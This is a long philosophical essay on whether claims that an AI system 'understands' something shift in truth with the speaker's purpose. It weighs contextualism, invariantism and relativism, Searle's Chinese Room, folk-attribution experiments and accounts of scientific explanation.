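Invariantists can explain many shifting judgements without supposing that the truth shifts too. When accuracy matters in a conversation, saying that someone understands the subject suggests that she is accurate, so a careful speaker won't say it of someone inaccurate, even if it is true. On this view, the vendor who told a hospital that his system understands drug interactions would have misled the hospital with a true statement.

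Morales Carbonell replies that using one fixed rule to decide the truth in every context would waste effort, because people would have to evaluate every feature of someone's understanding each time and then ignore most of the results when deciding what to say. But this is an argument about how minds work efficiently, and the truth of a sentence may depend on a condition that people can't check quickly.

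A contextualist has a better reply in Martin's case. Martin might avoid saying in the pub that he understands the tides because it would suggest something misleading, but that doesn't explain why he says he does not understand them. If the fixed standard is low enough to make his claim on the beach true, this denial is false, yet it sounds correct. The invariantist could instead choose a high standard and treat the claim on the beach as loose talk, like saying it is three o'clock at two minutes past. But a standard high enough for a physicist would make most of what parents, teachers and employers say about who understands what false.

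Neither option is absurd, since people do speak loosely and can also be too modest. But an invariantist has to say which standard is the fixed one, and we cannot tell that from what sounds right in different conversations.

### Do people who disagree about an AI contradict each other?

Mitchell and Krakauer mention an AI researcher who found Google's dialogue system LaMDA so good at conversation that the researcher came to believe such programs really do understand many concepts. People who share this view have accused those who reject it of "AI denialism". If "understands" worked like "tall", the accusation would be strange, because a tailor who calls a customer tall wouldn't accuse a basketball coach who disagrees of denying the facts about the customer's height. The two sides in this debate seem to think that they are contradicting each other, but contextualism seems to imply that they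 are talking past each other.

Contextualists can answer that people in the same debate share a conversation, which can have a single standard even when they disagree about what that standard requires. Then if one side says the systems meet the standard and the other says they don't, they contradict each other. This answer doesn't cover people in separate conversations. If the litigator reads the café owner's review a year later and says "No, she's wrong", a contextualist has to say that he has misunderstood her claim. But if ordinary speakers misjudge the word that easily, their feeling that Martin was right both times is also weaker evidence for contextualism.

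Another contextualist answer is that the two sides disagree about how people should use the word. Respondents to the 2022 survey had to supply their own definition of "understand", so some of their disagreement may have been about how to use it. Such a disagreement can be serious, because saying that a system understands may encourage people to trust it.

For a relativist, the litigator denies the same claim that the owner makes, so they contradict each other, and each is right, in their own context, to call the other's statement false. This preserves the feeling of contradiction but makes it harder to see why anyone should go on arguing, because if the owner has made no mistake by her own standard, the litigator can't show her one. Yet people who debate whether language models understand offer evidence and arguments that they expect to persuade the other side.

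*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the disputes about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If this is right, many researchers are defending rival theories of the same thing, and differing purposes would not make those theories all true. This favours invariantism for that debate. It has little bearing on the owner and the litigator, who need not have any theory of understanding and differ mainly in what they want from the system.

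Some apparent contradictions arise for a simpler reason, which all sides can accept: the speakers are talking about understanding different things. Morales Carbonell describes Agatha, who accepts an argument for the existence of mathematical objects although the argument does not support its conclusion. One person says that she didn't understand the argument, since otherwise she would have rejected it. Another says that she did, because she understood certain features of it. Neither has noticed that they are judging her understanding of different things, and they may agree about everything once they specify which things they mean.

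### Carrying a claim into another conversation

Another argument for invariantism comes from how people report what others say. In *A Tall Tale*, Cappelen and Lepore give the example of Sarah-Jane, who says "I went to Ottawa". If Rich reports this as "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", he gets it wrong, because "I" now refers to Rich. If people in a relevantly different context can accurately report what a speaker said by repeating her words, Cappelen and Lepore take that as evidence that the words are not context-sensitive. "Understands" seems to work this way. The litigator's report "The café owner said that the system understands leases" sounds true even though his standard is different from hers.

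They also test whether people can combine statements from separate conversations. If one speaker truly says "Yesterday John left" and another, on a different day, truly says "Yesterday Bill left", it doesn't follow that anyone could ever truly say "Yesterday John and Bill left". If people can always combine statements that use a particular verb, that suggests the verb means the same thing in each.

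Suppose a parent correctly says that a second-grader understands evolution, and a university correctly says the same of a professor. A contextualist who thinks the threshold for "understands" moves with context can accept that both understand evolution, because the professor easily passes the parent's lower threshold. The fact that the two statements can be combined therefore does not count against this kind of contextualism.

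The problem is greater if the context changes the weights. The system with broad knowledge of medicines passes only when scope has a weight of at least 0.5, while the system with firm knowledge passes only when scope has a weight of at most 0.4. The helpline can truly say that the broad system understands medicines, and the ward can truly say that the firm one does, but no single set of weights makes it true that both do. A buyer who heard both recommendations would naturally conclude that both systems understand medicines, which would be false. A contextualist can accept this and warn buyers about it, but must then admit that a very ordinary inference is unreliable.

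Contextualists can also question the tests, because by those tests "tall" is insensitive to context too. Cappelen and Lepore accept this result. They think someone can truly say that Mount Everest, the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the Empire State Building are all tall, and that all three share the property of tallness. But contextualists claimed only that "understands" works like "tall", so getting the same result for both words doesn't count against their claim.

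The disagreement is then partly about where context has its effect. On Cappelen and Lepore's view, a sentence has one minimal meaning, but a person can assert indefinitely many other things by uttering it, depending on the situation of the speaker, the audience and even whoever reports it. The café owner's sentence means only that the system understands leases, though she may also be asserting that it will draft a sound lease for a café. Her purpose therefore affects whether some of what she asserts is true, but not whether her sentence is true. For another café owner who relies on her recommendation, this view differs little from contextualism.

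Cappelen and Lepore say that a theory of meaning need only state that "A is tall" is true if and only if A is tall, and that what it takes to be tall is a question for metaphysics. The corresponding statement about "understands" would not help the owner and the litigator, who want to know whether the system understands leases.

Their best point against contextualists is that naming a comparison doesn't make a claim complete. A contextualist may find "tall" incomplete but be satisfied with "tall for a giraffe". Yet someone could measure a giraffe to the tip of its ear or to its snout, with its neck stretched or not, and compare it with living giraffes or with all giraffes that have ever lived. "Understands leases well enough for a café owner" is incomplete in the same way, because it doesn't specify which leases the speaker means, how many errors are acceptable or whether a lawyer checks the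 drafts. Stating the purpose makes the claim more specific without settling everything that could affect its truth.

Relativists have less trouble with reports, since they think the words express the same claim wherever people repeat them. Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson begin with a puzzle about reports of what someone said "might" be the case, and argue that relativism offers natural solutions to many of the puzzles that trouble contextualists. "Understands" may not raise the same puzzles, because "might" concerns what is possible given what people know, which can change over time.

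### Several meanings, or only degrees?

An invariantist might say that "understands" is ambiguous, as "bank" is. *Six misconceptions about large language models* separates functional from human understanding, and these could be two of the word's meanings. Systematic generalisation and multistep reasoning are signs of the first, while a body, continuous learning and a stable internal state would support the second. Each meaning could have its own fixed condition, and the context would only show which meaning the speaker had in mind.

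Using an ambiguous word once to cover two meanings tends to produce a pun. "The fisherman and the accountant both went to the bank" is a joke if only one of them went to a river. "The nurse and the chatbot both understand diabetes" doesn't sound like a joke, and people who object to it will probably call it false. This suggests that they hear one meaning and disagree about whether it applies to the chatbot. Two meanings would also be too few. The café owner, the litigator and the law teacher all want functional understanding of leases, but for different purposes, so each would need a separate meaning. Adding a meaning for every new purpose would be very close to contextualism.

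One can also accept that people apply a concept in different ways without making truth depend on who is judging. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) draws on Wittgenstein to defend a view of concepts that is pluralist but not relativist, and illustrates it with the understanding of generative AI. Such a pluralist could say that lawyers and physicists apply "understands" under different conditions, but deny that any one of them can make a claim of understanding true by adopting a convenient standard.

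An invariantist could also hold that understanding is only a matter of degree, that a plain "yes" is shorthand for "a lot", and that we should therefore ask how much a system understands instead of whether it does. But if understanding has several dimensions, the answer to that question also depends on the purpose. Neither the broad system nor the firm one understands medicines better overall until someone decides how much weight to give breadth and firmness.

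The invariantist can avoid weighting the scores by reporting them separately. "0.9 for scope and 0.5 for firmness" is equally true on the helpline and on the ward, and the people in each place can decide what to do about it. Someone's purpose will still have influenced the choice to measure scope and firmness rather than, say, speed, but that doesn't affect whether the results are true. This is probably the most useful form of invariantism for describing an AI system, though it gives up the plain yes-or-no statement that most people make.

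### When do ordinary people attribute understanding?

Both sides appeal to what sounds right, so what non-philosophers say matters. *Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) reports four online experiments comparing "understands why" with "knows why".

In the first, 142 adults in the United States read about a man named Richard and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement about him. In one story, Richard has heard that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit, but he can't answer any follow-up questions. In another, he knows many facts about general relativity and Mercury's orbit but has never connected them. Readers of the second story attributed little knowledge or understanding to him. Readers of the first were significantly more willing to say that he knows why the oddities occur than that he understands why (p = .014). Another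 group read that Richard explained the orbit with a coherent set of false beliefs, and also attributed very little understanding to him.

In the second experiment, a student named Edward learns why the dinosaurs died out. At first he knows of no connection with an asteroid. Then he learns only that an asteroid caused the extinction, then the basic mechanism of debris blocking the sunlight, and finally the complete mechanism. The 99 participants rated both his knowledge and his understanding higher at each successive stage. They rated his knowledge higher than his understanding at every stage except the first, where the two ratings did not differ significantly.

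The other two experiments related these ratings to trust. Participants read eight stories about people who accidentally press some keys and make an "X" appear on a computer screen. The people range from someone who knows almost nothing about computers to someone who knows more about the relevant hardware and software than anyone else. 65 participants rated what each person knew and understood, and whether the person would be worth consulting about a technical computer problem. On average, willingness to consult the person correlated more strongly with ratings of understanding (0.74) than with ratings of knowledge (0.68). When the question was only how to make an "X" appear, the correlations were almost identical (0.86 and 0.87). Another 47 participants judged how useful each person would be as an expert, and these judgements had a correlation of 0.72 with understanding and 0.62 with knowledge.

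This supports the idea that people use "understands" to pick out those who can help with a range of related problems. But as Wilkenfeld and colleagues point out, the correlations don't show that this is what the word is for. The researchers also excluded many participants, including 188 in the first experiment, for reasons such as not finishing or failing questions about the story, so the results describe fairly careful readers.

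The more important limitation for the dispute about truth is that the experiments varied how much a person could explain but kept the purpose of the conversation the same. Wilkenfeld and colleagues see their results as support for Kelp's view that a speaker's needs set the threshold. But an invariantist can explain them equally well by saying that "understands why" has a fixed standard, higher than the one for "knows why".

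There is more direct evidence about how purposes affect the use of "knows". Contextualists had assumed that ordinary speakers become less willing to say that someone knows something when more is at stake. Schaffer and Knobe (2012) describe a series of studies suggesting that people do not have these intuitions. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports a larger study, covering 17 populations in 11 countries, in which the effect of stakes depended on what participants were asked. When the description fixed how much evidence a person had, and participants judged whether she knew, higher stakes made no detectable difference. When participants judged how much evidence she should collect before she knew, the stakes did matter. The paper's conclusion is that people's beliefs about when to attribute knowledge differ significantly from how they actually attribute it. "Understands" may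 or may not behave in the same way, but a contextualist can't assume that ordinary judgements follow the stakes.

### Attributions to AI systems

People's judgements about AI depend partly on what they compare it with. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) had 529 people rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT and several other beings. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above adults, and below everything except robots for experience. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* describes people as "functionalist by default, essentialist by contrast", meaning that they judge a machine by its behaviour until a comparison makes them think it could never fully have what humans have. That paper concerns awareness, which people may treat differently from understanding.

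The way a system is presented sometimes matters too. Stone's participants gave similar ratings whether a news story described language models in human or computational terms. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports the effect stated in its title. Describing a system as a companion may suggest a purpose, but it may also change what people believe the system can do. A contextualist needs evidence that people change their verdict while their beliefs about the system stay the same.

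### What can these judgements show about truth?

People who attribute understanding to a machine may not believe that it has any. Datteri notes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025) that researchers have long held that someone can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that the robot really has beliefs. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (2026), Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues explore whether people regard the minds they attribute to robots as real. Someone who agrees that "this chatbot understands me" may mean it literally, may only be using a convenient way of speaking, or may have no opinion on whether it really does.

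Even sincere judgements can depend on things that seem irrelevant. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found that people's judgements about someone's understanding show a side-effect effect, meaning that they change with whether the side effects of an action are good or bad. If what people say determined what is true, how well a manager understands a policy could depend on whether its side effects did harm. Most philosophers would rather say that the participants were mistaken, but then they need a reason to trust the other judgements they use as evidence.

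Experiments can test whether competent speakers accept "it understands" for one purpose and reject it for another, as contextualists assume. If speakers do not, contextualism loses much of its support. If they do, the purpose might change whether the sentence is true or only whether it is suitable to say, and agreement ratings do not distinguish the two. Morales Carbonell adds that ordinary speakers may use "understand" for only some kinds of understanding, so even a complete theory of what they say would not be a theory of what understanding is.

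A better-designed experiment could still separate some of the theories. Researchers could give every participant a full description of the lease-drafting system, then present the café owner who says it understands leases and the litigator who says it doesn't. Participants would judge whether each statement is true, whether the speaker should have made it, and whether both speakers could be right. If contextualism describes their usage, they should tend to call both statements true and see no contradiction. If the purpose affects only what is worth saying, they should call just one statement true, even if they think both speakers chose sensible words. To test relativism, the researchers could also give the participants a purpose of their own, by telling half that they are about to sign a lease and the other half that they are about to go to court over one. Relativists would expect the two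 groups to reach different verdicts on both speakers, because they think truth depends on the purpose of the person judging.

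## Does understanding have a requirement that no purpose can remove?

Even the philosophers who give purposes the largest role keep some requirement that no purpose can remove. On Bachmann's account, a speaker in a hurry cannot waive the requirement of knowledge. Søndergaard denies that a student who copies from a neighbour understands the subject, however useful the copied answers are. If understanding has a requirement of this kind, a system that doesn't meet it does not understand, no matter who is speaking or what they need.

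Contextualists can accept that understanding has a requirement no purpose can remove. How much height something needs to count as "tall" varies between conversations, but a melody has no height, so nobody can truly call it tall in any of them. Similarly, understanding might always require some feature, while the purpose determines how much of it is enough. Invariantists have to show more than this, because they hold that the whole condition for understanding stays the same, including how much is enough.

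### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that understanding requires something a computer can't get just by running the right program. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give such answers because it contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI claimed that the machine literally understood the story.

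Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and both sets of answers seem equally good to outsiders. Yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. A more sophisticated program would make no difference, because he could follow its rules in the same way.

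Critics told Searle that understanding comes in many degrees and kinds, and that whether someone understands something is sometimes a matter for decision and not simply a matter of fact. He agreed but thought this irrelevant, because there are still clear cases in which the word literally applies and clear cases in which it doesn't. He understands stories in English, understands them less well in French and still less well in German, and does not understand them at all in Chinese. His car and his adding machine understand nothing. Searle considers it a metaphor to say that an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell. He says we talk about our tools as if they had minds because they are extensions of our purposes. On his view, a purpose can explain why someone says that a machine understands, but it cannot make the statement literally true. Lowering the threshold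 for understanding would not make it true either, because he thinks the computer's understanding is zero.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the question is empty because understanding comes in degrees. But it doesn't show that a computer answering questions about stories is a clear case. An adding machine may well be a clear case, but Searle needs the Chinese Room to put Schank's program in the same class, and many people who heard the argument rejected it. Words that depend on context also have clear cases. A man of 2.20 metres is tall in practically any conversation about men, but "tall" still varies with context in less extreme cases.

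### Could something other than the man understand Chinese?

One common reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules, scratch paper and stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

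The computer scientist John McCarthy responded in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) by distinguishing the man, whom he calls Mr Hyde, from the process that the man carries out, which he calls Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that the process does, provided that it meets certain other conditions. This exposes a weak step in Searle's answer, because a process need not have the same properties as the person who carries it out. For example, a quick-witted man can carry out a slow process. But McCarthy's point doesn't show that the process understands anything, and the two sides disagree about the "other conditions".

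Searle adds that whatever handles the English stories knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while whatever handles the Chinese ones knows only which squiggle follows which. He also thinks the reply would attribute understanding far too widely. We can describe a stomach as processing information, so if the right input, program and output were enough for understanding, it's hard to see why a stomach wouldn't understand something too.

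Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle replies that he could be inside the robot without knowing that some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs. He also points out that those who suggest this concede part of his argument, because they make understanding depend on causal relations with the outside world and not on symbols alone.

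Searle is more accommodating about a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer in its head that simulates a human brain. He agrees that it would be rational, even irresistible, to think this robot had a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would drop that view if we learned that a man inside was producing all its behaviour by following rules for meaningless symbols. So Searle accepts behaviour as a reason to attribute understanding, but he doesn't think understanding consists in behaviour. When critics asked how he knew that other people understand anything, he answered that he was asking what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do.

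### What understanding is and what is evidence for it

Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence for it. By analogy, a fever is a raised body temperature, while a thermometer reading is only evidence of a fever and can be wrong.

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree in this way about the scores of 83% and 76%. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on the test is at least part of understanding falling objects, while Dr Decode treats a score only as evidence of understanding. The discovery that LOOK-UP takes its answers from a table therefore gives Dr Decode a reason to discount its score, but gives Dr Benchmark no reason to reconsider.

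Few researchers treat scores quite as Dr Benchmark does. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers usually draw conclusions about something broader than the test questions, such as a general ability to reason, and often add unusual cases to see whether a system can handle them. They are then using the score as evidence of a wider ability or of something inside the system. The strength of this evidence depends on assumptions that may hold for people but not for machines. A law student's high score on the bar exam plausibly reflects relevant experience and an ability to handle new cases, as well as knowledge of the law. GPT-4 scored within the top 10%, but it had no experience of legal work, and its score may not have reflected the ability to generalise that the exam tests in humans. Even leading models have done markedly worse when researchers made small changes to familiar tests.

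The distinction also limits what we can infer from how people respond to different purposes. A hospital should test a model's understanding of medicine more thoroughly than the maker of a quiz game should, but perhaps only because a mistake would do more harm in the hospital, and not because "understands medicine" requires more there. If the hospital's tests then reveal that the model relies on shortcuts, an invariantist can say that the quiz maker's claim that the model understands medicine was false all along, even though it was reasonable on the evidence he had.

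### Four kinds of requirement

Chen and colleagues divide accounts of understanding into model-based and ability-based ones, and add two requirements that a theorist can combine with either. The causal history requirement is that the representation or ability came about through the right connection with the target. The experience requirement is that the system has certain feelings or other conscious states. Chen and colleagues apply each requirement to the two programs.

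| Where one looks | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | Separate observations | The general relation between time and distance |
| Score on the original test | 83% | 76% |
| Times missing from the table | Fails | Succeeds |
| Causal history | A direct link to real falling objects, if the entries are real measurements | Unspecified, though its success suggests some link |
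| Experience | No clear verdict | No clear verdict |

On a model-based account, EQUATION understands more because its formula represents how distance depends on time. Doubling the time, for example, multiplies the distance by four. LOOK-UP's entries may roughly fit this pattern, but nothing in the program represents it. A common objection is that having the right representation isn't enough if the system can't use it. If someone's brain encoded information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation but he often misapplied the law, we would hesitate to say that he understands it.

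Ability-based accounts avoid this problem, and they too can favour EQUATION if they count answers for times missing from the table, such as the roughly 31 metres EQUATION gives for 2.5 seconds. If its operators can change the value of g, EQUATION can also work out that an object on the moon would fall about 3.2 metres in two seconds, whereas LOOK-UP would need a new set of observations. Many philosophers think that being able to say what would happen if things were different is central to understanding.

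It is hard to infer the ability behind a system's performance from the performance alone. Even if EQUATION does well on every test in a vacuum, those tests can't establish whether it understands falling objects in general or only objects falling in a vacuum. Looking at the formula helps because it shows what the program would do in untested cases. Chen and colleagues mention this as one reason people who care about abilities might still look inside a system. Hybrid accounts go further and count both the representation and the ability as part of understanding.

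The causal-history requirement matters most when two targets are alike. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, from their conversations. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but it has never met her. Many people will want to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B., even though its internal state and abilities would suit both women equally well. The example is a less convincing reason to make history part of understanding itself. History may determine only which woman the system's information is about, not how well the system understands her. A system that had talked to Alex for years and learned nothing would have the right history but would not understand her.

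Experience seems most relevant to understanding people and their emotions. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother isn't saying that the girl can't define the word. But experiencing love may be the only way to acquire an adequate representation of it. If so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the experience would cause the understanding, but the understanding would consist in the representation. People often feel they have understood something when they haven't, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether they understand.

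### What is wrong with a look-up table?

Suppose an engineer needs only the times in LOOK-UP's table. She can say that the program is accurate, which is all that matters for her purpose. The further claim that it understands falling objects seems false, even though she will never ask about any other time. This suggests that understanding has a requirement her purpose doesn't remove: the system's success must come from something that would also work in some cases for which it has no stored answer. Wilkenfeld's 2013 definition similarly excludes people who can only repeat what they have memorised.

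Someone who sides with Dr Benchmark can reject this requirement, but must then accept that adding correct entries to LOOK-UP's table would deepen its understanding of falling objects. By the same reasoning, a telephone directory would understand a city's residents better with each new number. It's more natural to say that the table and the directory would contain more information.

This requirement is much weaker than Searle's. EQUATION meets it, but on Searle's view EQUATION understands nothing, because it only runs a program. The rules in the Chinese Room could be as general as EQUATION's formula, and the man would still not know what the symbols mean. So evidence that a language model can go beyond its training text is relevant to the weaker requirement, but it does not rebut Searle's argument.

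Searle requires the system to have causal powers equivalent to those by which the brain produces understanding. He does not restrict these powers to living tissue. He treats whether other materials could have them as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than that of chlorophyll. His requirement is very difficult to apply, because neither the system's behaviour nor its program can show that the system meets it. The argument for this stronger requirement is also incomplete unless one already accepts that the memorised process in the man's head understands nothing.

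### The case against looking for one thing

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, questions whether understanding consists in any single thing inside a person. He imagines someone writing the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another person watches and suddenly realises how to go on. The onlooker may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or simply written 41 with a feeling that it was easy. His understanding doesn't consist in any of these. Even the formula could occur to him without his understanding how to use it. He is right to say "now I understand" because of the circumstances in which the formula occurs to him, such as having learned algebra and used similar formulas before.

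This is a serious problem for a simple model-based account. An engineer who finds ½gt² inside a program has found something like the formula in the onlooker's mind, but still needs to know whether the program can use it. The circumstances Wittgenstein appeals to, however, include the onlooker's training and what he has learned to do, and these don't change with what other people want from him. So one can accept the example and still reject contextualism. The example doesn't help LOOK-UP either, since a person who had only memorised the first five numbers would be wrong to say that he could go on.

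Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, apply Wittgenstein's ideas to language models. The fallacy is to assume that language, meaning and understanding are each a single uniform thing, which the models lack. They describe a person who approaches a door with a heavy load and calls out "door!" A listener might understand the word in the sense that they can use it in sentences, or that they can point to a door. Realising that the person wants help takes social understanding, and opening the door takes another kind. Someone who answers "yes, it is" knows what a door is but hasn't realised that the person wants help. On this view, language models have a structural understanding of how words go together, and Sahlgren and Carlsson see no theoretical reason why this shouldn't count as real understanding.

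They also show how a single requirement can produce strange rankings. If understanding meant recognising what a speaker intends, a simple scripted chatbot that sorts restaurant booking requests into a few categories might understand language better than a model with near-human reading comprehension scores. This is a good argument against judging all understanding by one ability. But it doesn't rule out a minimal requirement that all kinds of understanding share, and Searle had already granted that there were different kinds.

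Their answer to the Chinese Room is that if "real" understanding makes no difference to behaviour, we need not worry about it. They imagine a robot doorman that hears "door!", sees the boxes and opens the door. They think it would be strange to deny that it understood. The argument is strongest if the doorman would also cope with situations it has never met. If we know only that it has behaved well so far, a difference inside it could still matter, just as the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION matters as soon as someone asks about a new time.

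Van Dijk and colleagues, in *Large Language Models*, defend a more pragmatic view. They argue that we cannot observe other people's mental states, but we attribute them because doing so helps us predict what people will do. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, we assume she wants to catch the bus and can predict that she may wave to the driver. Attributing understanding to a language model can be useful in the same way, for instance when a user wants to explain an error or decide how to phrase the next request. Van Dijk and colleagues also object that the Chinese Room relies on an idea of "real" understanding that nobody has explained, and that replacing the man inside with a Chinese speaker would change nothing for the people outside.

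Van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists may have good reason to avoid such attributions, because a scientific description has to fit with other theories and cover a wide range of cases. These different practical needs explain why the same attribution can be acceptable at home and out of place in a laboratory, but they don't establish that it is true in either place. Treating a thermostat as if it believed the room was cold may help someone predict when the heating will come on, but few people would conclude that it has beliefs. Useful predictions also depend on facts that no one's purpose can change. For example, anyone who expects LOOK-UP to behave like something that understands falling objects will find that this prediction fails at 2.5 seconds.

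Stokhof calls understanding a "travelling concept", which people recognise as the same across different practices even though its features change somewhat. We expect different things of a school pupil, an engineer and a mathematics professor when we say that they understand calculus. But the concept can vary only so far, because human needs, human bodies and the physical world limit which practices make sense. In every case he finds, understanding is connected with an ability to act. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and should stay in bed. It doesn't understand his situation, because it can't adapt its response to what matters.

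Stokhof therefore doubts that chatbots which only produce text understand language as people do. We often use people's verbal answers as a convenient test of their wider abilities. Someone who says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but cannot find either on a map doesn't know where Amsterdam is. Stokhof says that people who still credit such a chatbot with understanding language are "forking the concept". A system that could also act in the world might reunite the two versions of the concept, depending on how it acted and whether people accepted it as a participant in their practices. Booking a table may be the same action whether a person or a system does it, but this is less clear for consoling a friend, which a person might do by silently embracing her.

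The concept of understanding may change as people live with AI systems, and Stokhof thinks this is partly up to us. But no individual speaker's purpose can remove its connection with action.

### Can a purpose choose the account?

Chen and colleagues match ability-based accounts to tools and model-based accounts to systems that people study. They also consider systems used as companions, teachers or therapists. People may want these systems to understand them as individuals, so causal history and experience plausibly matter more.

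Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists disputing whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found parts of the system that correspond to key features of anxiety, and another relies on its excellent test results. A third considers its training and its interactions with the world, while the fourth wants to know whether it experiences anxiety. Unless they say which account of understanding they are using, they will talk past one another. Choosing an account to suit the purpose could help, but it might replace their dispute with four separate ones instead of settling it.

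Suppose a clinic uses this system as a therapy chatbot. The manager wants patients to recover, a researcher wants to learn how anxiety works, and a patient wants to know whether anyone understands what she is going through. On a pluralist view, "understands anxiety" has several senses, each with its own fixed condition, and people's purposes determine only which sense interests them. If the chatbot responds well to anxious patients, it understands anxiety in the performance sense, whether the manager or the patient says so.

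For a contextualist, by contrast, the manager's "it understands anxiety" could be true and the patient's false even if "understands" is not ambiguous. Stokhof's view is closer to contextualism than Chen and colleagues' view is, because he thinks statements about understanding are true or false only relative to a comparison class, such as four-year-olds or experts. Recommending an account for a particular use does not commit Chen and colleagues to contextualism, and their advice is not evidence for it.

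People who use different accounts of understanding are sometimes asking about the same thing and sometimes not. The manager and the researcher may be asking about the same thing. If the chatbot responds well to patients unlike any in its training data, that is some evidence that it has a good internal model of anxiety, so the manager's results are relevant to the researcher's question. The patient, however, may be asking whether the chatbot knows what anxiety feels like. If so, a vendor who replies with test results is answering a different question rather than applying a lower standard to hers.

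A system's use doesn't always determine a single account of understanding. The clinic's chatbot is at once a tool for the manager, an object of study for the researcher and something like a companion for the patient. An AI psychiatrist that could prescribe drugs would need to get the dose right whether or not its patients felt understood. If developers could choose the account that suited their purpose, they would probably choose one that their system already satisfied. But stored answers aren't sufficient for any of these uses. A therapy chatbot that could only retrieve prepared replies would fail the manager, the researcher and the patient as soon as somebody told it something new.

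## Does what counts as an explanation depend on who is asking?

Someone who thinks that understanding has a requirement that applies whatever the purpose may expect explanation to have one too. For several decades, many philosophers of science thought it did, because they held that explaining a fact means giving a certain kind of argument for it, and whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on who hears it.

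Carl Hempel developed the most influential version of this idea, the covering-law model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an argument explains a fact on this model if it meets three conditions:

- the fact follows logically from the premises;
- the premises are true;
- at least one premise is a law of nature, and the fact would not follow without it.

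Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) contains a simple example. Someone puts two kilograms of copper at 60°C into three kilograms of water at 20°C, and after a while both are at 22.5°C. Why that temperature? Warming a kilogram of copper by one degree takes only a tenth of the heat that a kilogram of water needs. By the law of conservation of energy, the water gains as much heat as the copper loses. So if the final temperature is T,

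0.1 × 2 × (60 − T) = 1 × 3 × (T − 20)

and T must be 22.5.

Hempel thought that such an argument gives people understanding by showing that they should have expected the result. He required a law because other true generalisations don't explain. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, we can deduce that a particular member is bald, but his membership does not explain his baldness. If the law was only statistical, Hempel required it to make the event highly probable. He knew that a physicist's explanation may mean nothing to a layperson, but he did not think this affected whether it was an explanation.

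### The flagpole and its shadow

Suppose a flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long when the sun is about 53 degrees above the horizon. At that angle, an upright object is 4/3 as tall as its shadow is long. Since light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole (100 ÷ (4/3) = 75), or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow (75 × 4/3 = 100). Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions, but the length of the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 100 feet high. At most, the second deduction explains how someone could find out the height.

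Hempel's conditions also let in irrelevant facts. John Jones takes birth control pills, and no man who takes them becomes pregnant. We can deduce that he won't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. The conditions also exclude some good explanations. Paresis, a disease of the brain, develops only in people with untreated syphilis. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, even though few people with untreated syphilis develop it.

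Wesley Salmon, who devised the example of the pills, came to think that explanations must cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the other way around. His test for a causal process does not refer to anyone's interests. The process must be able to carry a mark, as a baseball keeps a scuff while it flies. A moving object's shadow can't, because a distortion made at one spot disappears as the shadow moves on, unless someone keeps intervening. On this account, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it.

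Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, calls Hempel's conception epistemic, because it concerns what people could have expected, and his own ontic, because it concerns how events fit into objective patterns in the world. The two conceptions differ on improbable events. A uranium atom is very unlikely to decay in any given second. If it does, Hempel has to call the decay unexplained, while Salmon can say that the statistical law for such atoms explains the decay as well as it would explain a probable event.

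Craver belongs to the same tradition, holding that facts such as the flow of ions are themselves the explanations. Michael Strevens treats communication as a separate subject. He tells philosophers to look past the ways scientists communicate to "the explanatory facts themselves". He says philosophers may study those ways of communicating, but only as an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion, in order to see the stars better. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) quotes this passage from his 2008 book. On this view, who is asking affects what a speaker should mention, but not what explains what.

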